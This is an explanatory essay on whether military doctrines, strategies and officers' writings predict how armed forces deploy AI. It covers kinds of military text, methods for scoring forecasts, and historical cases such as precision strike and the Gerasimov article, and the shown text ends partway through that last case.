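# Do military doctrines and officers' writings predict how armed forces deploy AI?

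## Military texts, military AI and the meaning of prediction

Armed forces write a lot about how they intend to fight, and a growing share of that writing has concerned artificial intelligence (AI) since about 2018, when the US Department of Defense issued an AI strategy. The texts include official manuals, ministry strategies and internal rules, as well as officers' books, articles and speeches. Outsiders study them because the systems themselves are mostly secret, and a written plan is often the earliest public sign of what a force wants. These plans may not be reliable signs, because an army can write for years about a weapon it never buys or use one for years before any manual mentions it.

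Manuals give instructions, strategies set priorities and officers' articles argue a case, so few of these texts are forecasts in the ordinary sense. Treating them as predictions means asking whether someone who believed a text when it appeared would have better anticipated what the force looked like a few years later than someone who had not read it. The answer depends a good deal on who wrote the text and what power that author had.

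### The kinds of text

Doctrine is officially endorsed guidance on how a force should fight, written by headquarters staffs and approved by senior commanders. In the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Publications*, the most senior US officers describe their doctrine as what is "taught, believed, and advocated as to what is right". Commanders still have discretion in applying it. Since January 2019 American joint doctrine has counted as official advice, with the commander's judgment paramount, and the UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Defence Doctrine* (2022) is likewise authoritative but requires judgement in its application. Forces produce doctrine mainly to teach their own people, and they publish it partly because allies need to read it too. Much of it distils what has worked in past operations, so it is slow to reflect new technology.

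A strategy paper is a published statement of goals, priorities and sometimes deadlines. Ministries write these papers, and many of the intended readers are outside the armed forces, such as legislators who approve funding, potential contractors, allies and rivals. Combat units don't have to obey them. The British doctrine separates policy, a statement of intent or a commitment to act, from strategy, which joins the ends to ways and means. Many AI papers give little detail on means, at least on the military side. When Vestner surveyed the field in *Military Operations and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), around 50 states had official AI strategies, most of which barely covered defence.

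A policy directive is a binding internal order on what the force may build or use and who must approve it. The best-known example is the US directive on autonomy in weapons, first issued in 2012. A directive mostly helps predict what the force will not do, or will do only with a particular official's approval, while the directive remains in effect.

An operating concept describes how a force wants to fight in future, often with equipment it does not yet have, and it can become doctrine. The US Army adopted multidomain operations as its operating concept in 2022 and wrote top-level doctrine around it. The concept combines effects on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace. *How the Army Fights* (2026), which the Army's vice chief of staff issued in October, builds on that concept and directs the service to align its training, doctrine and force structure with it.

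Practitioner writing covers books, articles and speeches by serving or retired officers, under their own name or a pen name. It is not binding, and the author usually says so. When Spencer urged soldiers in *What Is Army Doctrine* to use their manuals, he was a serving US Army major, and the article ends with a notice that the views are his own and not official policy. An officer writing this way can take positions that the institution has not yet taken, but the reader cannot tell whether anyone who controls a budget agrees. An authoritative text, meaning one that an institution has coordinated and approved, is a safer guide to what the institution has decided, though it generally appears later.

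Outsiders almost never see the documents that rank below all of these. Vestner lists strategy and doctrine alongside plans, rules of engagement and orders, and the orders determine what a unit does next. Published texts come several steps before any actual use.

### What different countries publish

The United States publishes most of its doctrine, but the full list of joint publications is available only to people with a military access card, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Home*. Britain, by contrast, puts all its unclassified joint doctrine online. The US military can also restrict manuals that were once public. The Federation of American Scientists' *Pentagon Tightens Grip on Unclassified Information* reports that anyone could read the 2005 edition of an Army manual on working dogs, but only the Defense Department and its contractors could read the 2011 edition.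 Cyber warfare is a more relevant precedent for AI because it is also a new technical field. The Pentagon kept its first joint doctrine on cyberspace secret for a year and a half (Federal News Network, 2014). Much of the released version repeated what officials had already said in public, so the secrecy may have kept less from outside readers than they feared, but anyone dating the doctrine by its public release would have placed it eighteen months too late.

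China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) has no single term for doctrine and refers instead to operations regulations, operational methods and operations laws, according to Finkelstein's *The PLA's New Joint Doctrine* (2021). In November 2020 state media announced new guidelines on joint operations, the first update in twenty years. The guidelines bind the regulations beneath them, which makes them more binding than the American equivalent. The PLA did not release the text, so Finkelstein worked from 37 articles, most of which repeated the same official phrases, and a few clearly sanctioned interviews with officers and retired officers.

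Regulations on Military Theory Work, which govern how the PLA develops the ideas behind its doctrine, took effect on 1 March 2026, again without a published full text. Tang (2026), in *PLA Reshapes Military Theory Development System for Future Warfare*, pieced together their substance from a press release, a ministry spokesperson's explanation and a series in the army's newspaper. So when a Chinese text predicts Chinese practice poorly, the fault may lie with the document itself or with a foreign analyst's reconstruction of it, and outsiders often cannot tell which.

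Other forces publish principles, or very little. In mid-2021 Vestner found no Russian policy on military AI, only ten recommendations from a 2018 conference that served as an unofficial basis. In France, an ethics committee had issued an opinion on autonomous weapons, but the defence minister had not yet approved it. The only public document anywhere that was labelled as doctrine and dealt with autonomy in military systems was a British publication on unmanned aircraft.

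### The kinds of military AI

That last finding seems odd because weapons able to select and engage targets without a person's involvement at that moment have existed for decades, as Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) note in *Stop Saying "AI"*. Doctrine had not caught up with them, at least in public. They argue more broadly that the label "AI" lumps together systems with different uses and faults, and that people should name the system they mean. Most of the systems discussed in the military texts fall into four groups.

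- **Decision-support systems** analyse data and recommend targets or actions to a person. Israel's Gospel sifts drone footage, intercepted communications and surveillance data, and proposes buildings and other structures to strike.
- **Terminal guidance** is onboard software that steers a munition over the last stretch to its target, often after the radio link is lost. The Ukrainian manufacturer TAF Drones sells a "Last Mile module" for this purpose.
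- **Autonomous weapons**, once activated, select and engage targets without further human action. The Israeli Harpy, which attacks radars, is an old example.
- **General language models** answer questions and draft text in ordinary language, and suppliers advertise them to armed forces for writing briefings and reports. Anthropic's Claude is one.

These categories overlap. Wood and colleagues count last-stretch guidance as a limited form of autonomous weapon. It makes sense to score it separately, because a person has usually chosen the target, or narrowed the choice tightly, before the software takes over. Language models can also be part of decision-support systems. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a 2026 commentary from a London defence think tank, cites press reports that US forces used Claude within the Maven Smart System, a data and targeting platform built by Palantir, during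 their strikes on Iran.

Much military AI falls outside the four groups and attracts less attention. The US Defense Logistics Agency alone reports more than 200 use cases and 55 models, at various stages of deployment.

### From purchase to use

The phrase "stages of deployment" is vague, and using it loosely makes the texts look more accurate than they are. If every contract and demonstration counts as AI in service, almost any prediction will seem to come true early.

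A purchase here means a contract or a delivery. In 2025 the Pentagon contracted for $800 million of work across OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. These contracts show intent backed by money, but they do not show that anyone uses the products. A purchase can also be reversed. RUSI describes a messy separation between the Pentagon and Anthropic, although Claude had been the first model of its kind in classified systems.

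In a test, a company or a force tries a system under conditions it controls. The German firm Helsing, for example, had its Centaur software fly a Saab Gripen E in air combat against a second Gripen flown by a pilot, while a human on board the first aircraft supervised. Trials with ordinary users come closer to real service. In one, described in DefenseScoop's *Army pilots AI-backed maintenance program to digitize manuals, streamline repairs* (2026), US soldiers can query an assistant for repair references and parts, though the Army could still drop it.

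A parade proves less, because it shows only that an object, or at least its outer shell, exists and that a government wants others to see it.

In exercises, soldiers use the system in an invented scenario, and the force running the exercise also grades the results. The Asia Society's *PLA Watch #22* (2026) judges that the PLA has relied on exercise scores that probably inflate its sense of accomplishment. Under the Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy, RUSI notes, American exercises that leave AI out are subject to review by cost directors. Organisers now have a reason to include AI whether or not it helps, so its presence in an exercise is weaker evidence than it once was of how forces will use it in the next war.

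Deployment means use in operations, so the Iran strikes qualify. Press accounts report that more than 1,000 targets were struck in the first 24 hours. According to RUSI, AI tools can fuse intelligence, identify and track objects, match weapons to targets, estimate collateral damage and assess the results in that kind of targeting, but RUSI could not establish how much human oversight those functions had.

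### Four questions for every text

It helps to split any prediction about military AI into four parts: what the force will use AI for, when, on what scale, and under how much human control.

*How the Army Fights* states that robotics, autonomous systems, AI and counter-drone capabilities "must reach formations at scale". The sentence partly answers the question of use by naming broad families of technology, but it gives no date, puts no number on "at scale" and does not mention control. A useful forecast must be able to turn out wrong, and this sentence hardly could, so it is nearly worthless as a forecast, however sound it is as guidance.

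A weapon has a human in the loop if a person must approve each attack, and a human on the loop if it can attack by itself while a person supervises and can intervene. People also use these terms for AI that isn't a weapon. In *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*, Ceder (2026) reports the command's head, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, saying that all its work with AI agents currently keeps a human in the loop. Eubank added that headquarters was working out, daily and weekly, what to let the agents do alone. No published manual is updated that often.

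A text can do well on one of the four and badly on another because each depends on different factors. Use is the easiest to foresee, because any competent officer can see the problems that AI might solve, such as too much surveillance data or jammed radio links, years ahead. It is also the easiest to get right without foresight, since an author who lists every conceivable use will miss few.

The timing of AI deployment depends on engineering, budgets and the outbreak of wars, none of which doctrine writers control. Even a text that gives a date may contain little that can be checked. For example, a US national commission on AI set 2025 as the year by which the armed forces should be "AI-ready", a condition that included organisational reform, new warfighting concepts and performance goals.

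Some analysts infer timing from a text that contains no timetable. Tang reasons that the PLA has only begun to overhaul its military theory, and therefore probably has no clear plans for military operations, including an invasion of Taiwan, for at least one to two years. This treats the regulations as a leading indicator, something observable now that changes the probability of a later event. The weakest part is the assumption that a force finishes its theory before it fights, since governments have gone to war with out-of-date manuals.

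The scale of deployment depends on money and factories, and a war can change both faster than any planning cycle. Human control is different because it is partly the ministry's own decision. A ministry that requires human approval for each attack can make its prediction true by enforcing the rule, but it can also write the rule so loosely that nothing would violate it. RUSI points out that several Western militaries require "appropriate" or "context-dependent" human involvement, and almost any practice could fit those words. The force may also change the rule under pressure, and outsiders can rarely observe the approvals.

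Whether a text's author has the power to carry it out matters in every case, and China provides an example of each situation. Looking back at the military reforms listed in a 2013 Communist Party decision, Finkelstein called the list a "high-fidelity roadmap" to what followed. The party could order commands merged and headquarters abolished, and it did. PLA doctrine also prescribes mission command, in which senior officers set the aim and juniors decide how to reach it. According to *The Transformation of the Chinese People's Liberation Army into a 'World-class Military'*, a 2025 study from the Berlin research institute SWP, practice is the opposite because Xi Jinping has concentrated decisions in his own hands and insists on strict party discipline.

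## How a text is turned into a forecast and scored

Scoring starts with the choice of texts, and a careless choice can determine the result before anyone checks a claim. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found that most arguments about forecasts ten or more years ahead rest on anecdote. Believers in such forecasts cite old ones that look prescient, and skeptics cite failures. Armies have published so much about AI that both sides could easily do the same with military texts.

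### Choosing the texts

The remedy is to pick texts by a rule that does not depend on whether they proved right. Holden Karnofsky, writing on the blog Cold Takes, used such a rule in 2022 to test old technology predictions. The forecasters had to have made many predictions but not be famous for the accurate ones. Karnofsky chose the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who were famous for entertaining fiction, and asked the research group Arb to check their predictions. A military equivalent would be to take every AI strategy that defence ministries published between two dates, or every article on AI in one service journal over five years.

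Even a neutral selection rule leaves the scorer many choices. The forum summary *Dan Luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy* reports that Luu scored a set of futurists, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and reached a much harsher verdict than Karnofsky did. Officers are not much like either group, because some of them help decide what their force buys. If scorers publish their selection rule, critics can at least try another one.

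Hindsight can also bias how people read the texts. Anyone scoring in 2026 knows about Israel's Gospel targeting system and will tend to find it in an ambiguous paragraph from 2017. It helps if one person extracts the claims and another, who has not read the texts, judges the outcomes, though both will still know about famous cases. The scorer also needs the edition that existed at the time, because forces revise their manuals to match what they have already done.

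### Weighing authority

The most developed guidance on judging whose views a text represents concerns China, where the PLA publishes a great deal and outsiders struggle to tell policy from opinion. Mattis (2015), in *Observations on PLA Studies*, recommends criteria from the CNA Corporation, an American research organisation. Under these criteria, an authoritative book is more likely to have principal editors and an editorial committee than individually named authors, and the relevant PLA departments will have coordinated its content.

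*So You Want to Be a PLA Expert?* (Mattis, 2015) applies the distinction to two well-known books. *Unrestricted Warfare* presents the individual thinking of two colonels. *The Science of Military Strategy* was written by 35 researchers at the Academy of Military Science, who coordinated the text with PLA departments. The academy reports to the Central Military Commission, the country's highest military body. A title alone doesn't show which institution produced a book, because China's National Defense University issues a textbook for senior officers that is also called *Science of Military Strategy*. The Jamestown Foundation's *What I Learned From the PLA's Latest Strategy Textbook* compares the 2020 revision of that textbook with the 2017 one and finds new detail on "intelligentization", the PLA's term for the shift to war shaped by AI. Comparing editions is a good way to read official prose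 because it separates the changes from the stock phrases.

Mattis also gives four warnings about Chinese military publications.

- **Errors.** In 2013 Chinese newspapers used helicopter "regiment" and "brigade" interchangeably, although some regiments had grown to brigade strength. Reports sometimes place officers in posts that they left long ago.
- **Unclear authority.** Any force that wants to fight in a coordinated way needs its officers to argue about tactics in print. Apart from factual news, most of what they write is opinion and does not state what the PLA intends.
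- **Desired capabilities described as existing ones.** The PLA wrote confidently about joint operations while some units still had Soviet-era equipment and the services had trouble working together.
- **Deliberate influence.** Many officers who take part in public debate belong to the political warfare and propaganda side of the PLA, and write to deter rivals or mould opinion. Some are just airing strong personal views.

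Mattis judges such publications "not reliable enough on their own as indicators of future PLA activities", although their existence does show that the PLA is serious about fielding a modern force. That judgment is eleven years old, but Tang reports that the PLA's own newspaper has since made some of the same complaints, criticising military research for setting its own agenda and exaggerating its results. Regulations that took effect in March call for joint groups of experts, peers and likely users to evaluate new theory. If these evaluations were made public, outsiders could judge a text's authority better than they can from the editorial committee listed on its title page.

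Most of these warnings apply outside China too. A Western ministry that wants money from its legislature also has reason to describe a trial as a capability. Even an authoritative text can be wrong, because a committee can agree on something that never happens. It is safer to record each text's authority and score each grade of authority separately than to assume that the most authoritative texts will predict best.

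### Sorting the claims

One document can contain several kinds of claim, and each needs its own test. A description states what the force has now, so the scorer can check it immediately and treat it as a wish if it is false. A plan commits the force to do something, ideally with a date and a budget. The scorer can test a rule by checking whether the force does what the rule forbids. A wish states what the force ought to have, and should get a low probability until someone funds it.

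Signals to rivals are harder to interpret, because the author is trying to influence what a foreign reader believes. RAND's *The Signal and the Noise* (2021) offers six questions for deciding whether a Chinese threat really comes from the government. It applied them to threats against Australia by Hu Xijin, a prominent Chinese newspaper editor. Only one question got even a partial yes, and other Chinese government and media outlets had not amplified the threats. RAND judged Hu's threats extremely unlikely to be an authoritative signal.

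A text meant to deter an adversary can still be accurate. In *Chinese Anti-Ship Ballistic Missile (ASBM) Development*, Erickson (2013) traced the DF-21D, a Chinese ballistic missile for attacking moving aircraft carriers, through years of open Chinese publications. Erickson concluded that Beijing was letting out more information about the missile to strengthen deterrence, but also that the missile, which many outside commentators had dismissed, was real and in the field in small numbers. A text's deterrent purpose therefore gives more reason to doubt how well a weapon works than to doubt that it exists.

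### Rewriting a claim so that it can fail

A claim becomes a forecast when it has a date and a test it could fail. Muehlhauser's examples show how often old forecasts lack one or the other. A 1972 prediction that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to score. A 1964 prediction that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988 is harder to score because its author never said how accurate a reliable forecast must be. Another 1964 prediction, of a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991, came true in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people.

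The US Army said in October that AI and related systems "must reach formations at scale". A scorer might rewrite this as "by the end of 2029, at least a third of the Army's combat brigades will have used drones with onboard AI in an operation, and a source other than the manufacturer will have confirmed it". This forecast can turn out wrong, but the scorer supplied the one-third threshold, the date and the focus on drones. The scorer should therefore write a strict and a lenient version before looking at any outcome, and report both results. If a text gives no date, every text of its kind should get the same horizon, such as five years for strategy papers. If it doesn't mention human control, as in this case, that part of the score should stay blank.

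Deadlines need the same care. Luu's *Futurist predictions* quotes a claim that 86% of Kurzweil's predictions came true. Of 147 predictions, 115 were correct and another 12 were "essentially correct", meaning off by a year or two. Without those 12, the figure is 78%. An error of two years could matter a great deal to an army preparing for a war, though it may not matter much to a futurist.

The test also has to specify what someone would observe. Erickson warned that analysts would find no sharp line between the DF-21D's first operational capability and its full potential, which depended on satellites, data links and command systems. Outsiders could therefore check the forecast that China would field the missile, which American and Taiwanese officials separately confirmed, but the forecast that China would be able to hit a moving carrier in wartime remained unresolved.

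### Hits, false alarms and misses

Once the claims have dates, the simplest record counts hits, false alarms and misses. A hit is a use of AI that a text predicted and that appeared by the predicted date. A false alarm is a use that a text predicted but that did not appear by then, and a miss is one that appeared although no text had predicted it. People often forget a fourth group, the uses that no text predicted and that did not appear, but without it nobody can tell whether the texts were informative.

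Suppose a scorer lists 100 possible military uses of AI before opening any text. By the deadline the force has adopted 20 of them. The numbers are invented, but the pattern is plausible:

| | Force used it by the date | Force did not |
|---|---|---|
| Texts foretold it | 12 hits | 24 false alarms |
| Texts did not foretell it | 8 misses | 56 |

The same result can be presented favourably or unfavourably, since the texts predicted 60% of what the force adopted, but two-thirds of what they predicted was never adopted. Both proportions depend on how many texts the scorer read, because each extra article turns some misses into hits but also adds false alarms.

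### How far one text should move a forecast

The table also shows what a single text is worth. Before reading anything, a forecaster who knows only that forces adopt about 20 in 100 such uses should give each one a 20% chance. This is the base rate. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is simplest in terms of odds:

*odds after reading = odds before reading × likelihood ratio*

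A 20% chance means odds of 1 to 4. The likelihood ratio is how often such a text appears before a deployment divided by how often it appears when no deployment follows. In the table, the texts predicted 12 of the 20 uses that occurred (60%) and 24 of the 80 that did not (30%), so the ratio is 2. Multiplying the odds by 2 gives 2 to 4, which is a probability of 33%. The table shows the same result directly, since 12 of the 36 predicted uses occurred. The text raises the estimated probability of deployment, but the deployment is still more likely not to happen.

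If every force writes about AI whether or not it is buying any, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the text should barely change the forecast. Repetition also adds little evidence, so it would be a mistake to multiply the odds once for each of the 37 largely repetitive articles that Finkelstein collected on China's joint operations guidelines.

A drop in publications can also be evidence. Chinese publications on the anti-ship missile dipped sharply between 2004 and 2006, and Erickson thinks engineers were probably testing parts of it then, which made the subject more sensitive. But a dip alone could equally mean that a force had lost interest.

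Real likelihood ratios for military AI are hard to find, but Wong (2026), in *Forecasting the use of force*, estimated something close. He tested whether Chinese official threats against Taiwan come before military action or replace it. Some scholars argue that leaders who threaten in public feel bound to follow through, and others that autocrats bluster so that they can back down without looking weak. Wong listed 19 phrases that imply unspecified bad consequences and measured their share of the words in 1,111 articles about Taiwan in *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper, from 2016 to 2022. A rise of one percentage point in that share went with 2.7 times the odds that a news-based database would record a Chinese use of force against Taiwan the next day. At those odds, a 20% chance would become about 40%. One percentage point is a big rise, though, since the most threatening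 article scored only 2.06%.

Wong's result is good evidence that an official text can contain information about what a force will do. But it concerns a government's decision over one day, while adopting a technology takes years and also depends on engineers. The result is also based on China's most authoritative newspaper, and Wong suggests that lower-ranking outlets may bluster more.

### The Brier score

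Counting hits and false alarms treats every claim as a yes or no. Forecasts given as probabilities are usually scored with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, explains that the Brier score is "proper", meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probabilities they really believe. Some projects use a different scale, such as the 0 to 2 scale in *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024), on which always forecasting 50% scores 0.5 instead of 0.25.

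Suppose a text yields ten claims, the scorer gives each a 70% chance, and six come true. Each of the six contributes (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, and each of the other four contributes 0.7² = 0.49, so the average is (6 × 0.09 + 4 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.25. Someone who had not read the text and gave every claim a 50% chance would also score 0.25, whatever happened, so by this measure reading the text did not improve the forecast.

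MacKay's account of the score's components shows where the forecast went wrong. Overconfidence added only (0.7 − 0.6)² = 0.01 to the score. The other 0.24 is the uncertainty in a set of events of which 60% happen, and the forecast removed none of it because it gave every claim the same probability. If the scorer had put 90% on five claims backed by budgets and 50% on the other five, and the same six claims had come true, including all five backed by budgets, the score would have been 0.13 instead of 0.25.

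The text almost never gives these probabilities. Muehlhauser found that old forecasts usually either omit how confident their authors were or express it in words such as "likely", which cover a huge range. The scorer therefore has to assign the probabilities based on the kind of claim and the authority of the text, again before looking at outcomes. Because the score depends on the scorer's judgment as well as the text, two scorers may get different results from the same manual.

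### The forecast to beat

A coin is a weak baseline for judging a forecast. MacKay's alternative is the historical frequency, which is easy to look up. In a dry place where it rains one day in ten, someone who says 10% every day scores 0.09, so a weather forecaster who scored 0.25 there would be useless. On the ten military claims, the same comparison could favor the text. If forces had historically carried out only 20% of such plans, a forecaster who said 20% each time would have scored 0.40, and the text's 0.25 would look fairly good.

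The score then depends on choosing the right historical baseline, and military AI has little history to draw on. A scorer could use the share of announced weapons programmes that arrived on time, or assume that a force will go on doing what it already does. Muehlhauser suggests polling educated people when the forecast is made, or extending an existing trend in a straight line. MacKay also cautions that scores earned on different sets of events can't be compared fairly. British texts could score better than Chinese ones only because the British claims were easier to get right.

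A worse forecaster can outscore a better one by luck. MacKay compares a forecaster whose probabilities are ten points off with one who knows the true probabilities. On questions that are close to even, the worse forecaster still scores better 16% of the time over 100 questions and 2% of the time over 400. The same arithmetic gives about 38% over ten questions. If each of the ten military claims had exactly a 70% chance of coming true, six or fewer would still come true about one time in three. Few armies have published 100 checkable claims about AI, so the differences between their scores will mostly be too small to trust.

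### Secret outcomes

Armed forces hide much of their use of AI, so a scorer who treats "no public evidence" as "did not happen" will count some hits as false alarms. Suppose two of the four claims that seemed to fail in the example are only unconfirmed. If both came true, the score improves from 0.25 to 0.17, and the scorer should report that range. Secrecy also hides misses, because nobody can count an unpredicted use that no outsider has seen. The problem is worst for claims about human control, because a person's approval of an attack seldom leaves any public trace.

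### Texts that cause what they foretell

Some texts come true because people obey them. The Chinese Communist Party, for example, began carrying out its 2013 list of military reforms about two years later. Such texts are still useful for forecasting, since an order from someone with the power to enforce it is about the best predictor there is. But the reason they came true matters when a scorer uses a record on one subject to judge forecasts on another. The party can order headquarters to merge, but an order can't make an algorithm recognise a tank, so a good record on reorganisation is weak evidence about AI.

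A unit ordered to adopt AI may also just relabel software it already had, which would count as a hit under a lenient test. Conversely, a rival may read a text and find a countermeasure that makes the force drop the idea. The forecast would then count as a false alarm, even though the author may have understood the weapon well. For each claim, the scorer should therefore note whether the institution behind the text controls the outcome, and separate the claims where it does from the rest.

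## What military writings predicted before AI

Older military forecasts whose dates have passed can provide a baseline for AI texts. The most careful count is in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018) by Alexander Kott, who was chief scientist of the US Army Research Laboratory, and Philip Perconti, who directed it. They scored 1990s forecasts of which technologies would exist by 2020 and found them 76% accurate, which is surprisingly high. However, they tested whether a technology existed, which is an easier question than whether an army used it as its doctrine described.

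### Forecasts for the year 2020

Kott and Perconti searched for works published between 1990 and 2000 that described warfare in 2020, and kept five: a magazine article, a think-tank report, a Brookings Institution book by Michael O'Hanlon, papers from an Army study group, and a novel by Ralph Peters, then an Army intelligence officer. From these they took 81 forecasts. One was that swarms of armed drones would be able to destroy large numbers of ground targets. Several concerned what people would now call military AI, such as sensors with onboard target recognition and munitions that home in on a tank by themselves.

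Ten civilian Army scientists, all with doctorates and 20 to 30 years of experience, scored the forecasts on a scale from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). They could skip subjects outside their expertise. At least four scientists rated each forecast, for a total of 637 ratings. Where the scientists disagreed, Kott and Perconti took the prevailing view, giving extra weight to the raters who knew the subject best.

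A forecast counted as entirely true if, by 2020, any technologically developed country had a complete system that had passed its tests, was on sale, or was in use, even as an experiment. The average score was 0.76. By looser measures, Kott and Perconti found that 81% of the forecasts were at least half true and 89% pointed in a direction that researchers were still pursuing with success. The 89% figure includes weapons that nobody had finished, so it is little help in predicting deployment. If half-true forecasts count as failures, 59 of the 81 forecasts (73%) succeeded.

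Forecasts about information did much better than forecasts about physical things. The 38 forecasts on sensing, cyber and electronic warfare, and command averaged 0.87, while the 43 on weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65. Sensing scored 0.95, and weapons fired at targets in direct view scored 0.50. The gap is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.004, or 0.035 if half-true forecasts count as failures). An earlier study by Albright, which Kott and Perconti cite, found the same pattern in forecasts made in 1967 for 2000. About 80% of those on computers and communications were right, against fewer than half in other fields. Albright attributed this to the steady rise in computing power and fall in its cost, already under way in 1967, which gave forecasters a trend to follow. This is encouraging for texts about AI, since most AI is information technology.

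### Why doctrine is harder to get right

We should expect doctrine to score lower than 76%. Kott and Perconti left out statements that were too vague to judge, such as "growing role of information", and doctrine is full of these. They also accepted a system from any country, whereas a doctrine's predictions concern one force. And they didn't ask whether anyone had fielded the technology at scale, because armed forces often don't field a technology until there is a war, and they wanted to measure technical progress separately from politics. That was sensible for people who manage research budgets, but it leaves out most of what a reader of doctrine wants to know, including scale and human control. An army can't use a weapon that doesn't exist, so the share of these predicted weapons that any one army had fielded by 2020 must have been lower, probably much lower.

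Some forecasts in the sample also contradict each other, so a reader in the 1990s would have had to choose between them. O'Hanlon expected no electromagnetic guns on ground or air platforms by 2020, while Peters expected one on a gunship. A bigger problem, which Kott and Perconti acknowledge, is that they didn't count the developments that the forecasts missed, so nobody can tell how much would still have surprised a reader of all five works.

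Measured accuracy also depends heavily on how a study treats dates. Kott and Perconti cite work by Fye and colleagues that counted a technology forecast as successful only if the event happened within a set margin of the predicted year, equal to 30% of the time between the forecast and that year. Of the forecasts looking eleven or more years ahead, 14% met this standard.

Officials who promote their own programmes are probably worse forecasters than the writers in the sample. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, a 2026 article on American weapons programmes, describes the Navy's electromagnetic rail gun, which its managers called revolutionary. The Navy spent about $500 million on it over fifteen years and cancelled it in 2021. A former Air Force secretary suggested that a laser carried on a Boeing 747 might rank with the atomic bomb and the jet engine, but the Pentagon mothballed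 it in 2011. These are hand-picked failures, so they don't give a failure rate. The article argues more generally that people overestimate what a technology will do in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Kott would probably accept some of this, since *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past* (Kott 2019) argues that the Army should have seen in the 1990s that the technology for its Future Combat System was decades away. A strategy paper with a five-year deadline belongs to the short run, where optimism distorts forecasts most.

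### Precision strike in three countries

A text can describe future war correctly and still mislead readers about the force that published it. This happened with precision strike, in which sensors find a distant target and guided weapons hit it quickly. Dima Adamsky's *The Culture of Military Innovation* (2010) compares how three countries approached it.

| | Theory of a new kind of war | Weapons and sensors | Use in war |
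|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | From the mid-1970s | Never enough of them | A few local operations in Afghanistan |
| United States | Early 1990s | From the late 1970s | Iraq, 1991 |
| Israel | From the mid-1990s, official concept in 2006 | After the 1973 war | Lebanon, 1982 |

Soviet officers argued that microelectronics, lasers and guided munitions amounted to a revolution in warfare, and Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the General Staff from 1977, championed the idea. Its central concept was the reconnaissance-strike complex, a network of sensors, command posts and long-range precision weapons that could destroy a target before it moved. Adamsky's chapter *The Soviet Military-Technical Revolution* describes a classified five-volume guide to operations with comments from most of the senior leadership. Ogarkov also tested the ideas in large exercises between 1980 and 1984.

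The Soviet Union never fielded the weapons on the scale the theory required, even though the texts were highly authoritative. Ogarkov quarrelled with the defence minister and lost his post in 1984. The economy could not support the change, and Mikhail Gorbachev's government was unwilling to pay for it. Ogarkov himself warned in the mid-1980s that there were too few of the new weapons.

The Americans built the weapons first. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, developed stealth aircraft, radar planes and guided missiles to offset the Soviet advantage in numbers, and the Army's 1982 doctrine, AirLand Battle, called for strikes on Soviet reinforcements far behind the front. American intelligence translated the Soviet writings and described the reconnaissance-strike complex accurately. But according to *The Impact of Cultural Factors on the US Revolution in Military Affairs*, Adamsky's American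 chapter, analysts concluded that no foreseeable combination of the new technologies would revolutionise warfare. A small Pentagon office under Andrew Marshall took the Soviet argument seriously, and its 1992 assessment persuaded much of the defence establishment. By then the coalition against Iraq had already fought much as the Soviet theorists had described, so their writings had predicted American practice better than Soviet practice.

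The plainer American manual was the better guide to what American forces would do. A reader of AirLand Battle in 1982 would have expected deep precision strikes, and American forces carried them out nine years later, though in a different place and against a different enemy. Adamsky's claim that the weapons came long before the theory depends on what counts as theory. William Perry, the Pentagon official in charge of developing precision weapons, said in 1978 that they could revolutionise warfare. The historian Azar Gat argues that American and NATO doctrine incorporated the new technology at about the same time as the Soviets were theorising about it. Adamsky finds Gat persuasive on the dates but replies that most American officials still saw the weapons as a way to do the old job better.

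Israel used precision weapons before it had a theory for using them. In 1982 its air force destroyed 19 Syrian anti-aircraft missile batteries in Lebanon's Bekaa Valley in two hours, then shot down more than 20 Syrian fighters without losing an aircraft. The chapter *The Israeli Revolution in Military Affairs* describes a force that combined sensors, jamming and guided missiles into one system without changing its doctrine before or after. As defence minister, Yitzhak Rabin listened to reformers who wanted to reorganise the force around precision weapons, but he added the weapons to the existing force instead. Israel approved a matching concept of operations only in 2006, months before another war in Lebanon. Many officers didn't understand its vocabulary and commanders applied it only in part, so the way Israel fought that war matched the text poorly.

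Adamsky attributes the order of events to strategic culture, a military's shared habits of thought and organisation. Soviet officers valued broad theory, and the General Staff had the people and authority to produce it. American officers preferred practical fixes, trusted technology, and worked in separate services that innovated from below. Israeli officers improvised and paid little attention to rules and rank. If Adamsky is right, a forecaster should expect Russian texts to appear before Russian equipment, American equipment before American theory, and Israeli practice before Israeli manuals.

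The three cases are weaker support for this than they look. They aren't independent, because the Soviets were reacting to American tests, the Americans later borrowed Soviet ideas, and the Israelis studied both. Culture also explains which country theorised first better than it explains what each country fielded. Adamsky himself attributes the Soviet failure mostly to politics and money. Culture might justify a different starting estimate for each country, but evidence about budgets and factories should be able to override that estimate.

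### The "Gerasimov doctrine"

In 2014 many Western commentators overrated a Russian article, after American analysts had underrated the Soviet texts. In February 2013 General Valery Gerasimov, chief of the Russian General Staff, argued in the newspaper *Military-Industrial Courier* that non-military means had sometimes become more effective than weapons in reaching political goals, and that states now used four non-military measures for every military one. A year later Russian troops without insignia seized Crimea. According to Monaghan's *The 'War' in Russia's 'Hybrid Warfare'* (2016), some readers then called the article "prophetic", and many took it as the outline of a new Russian form of war.

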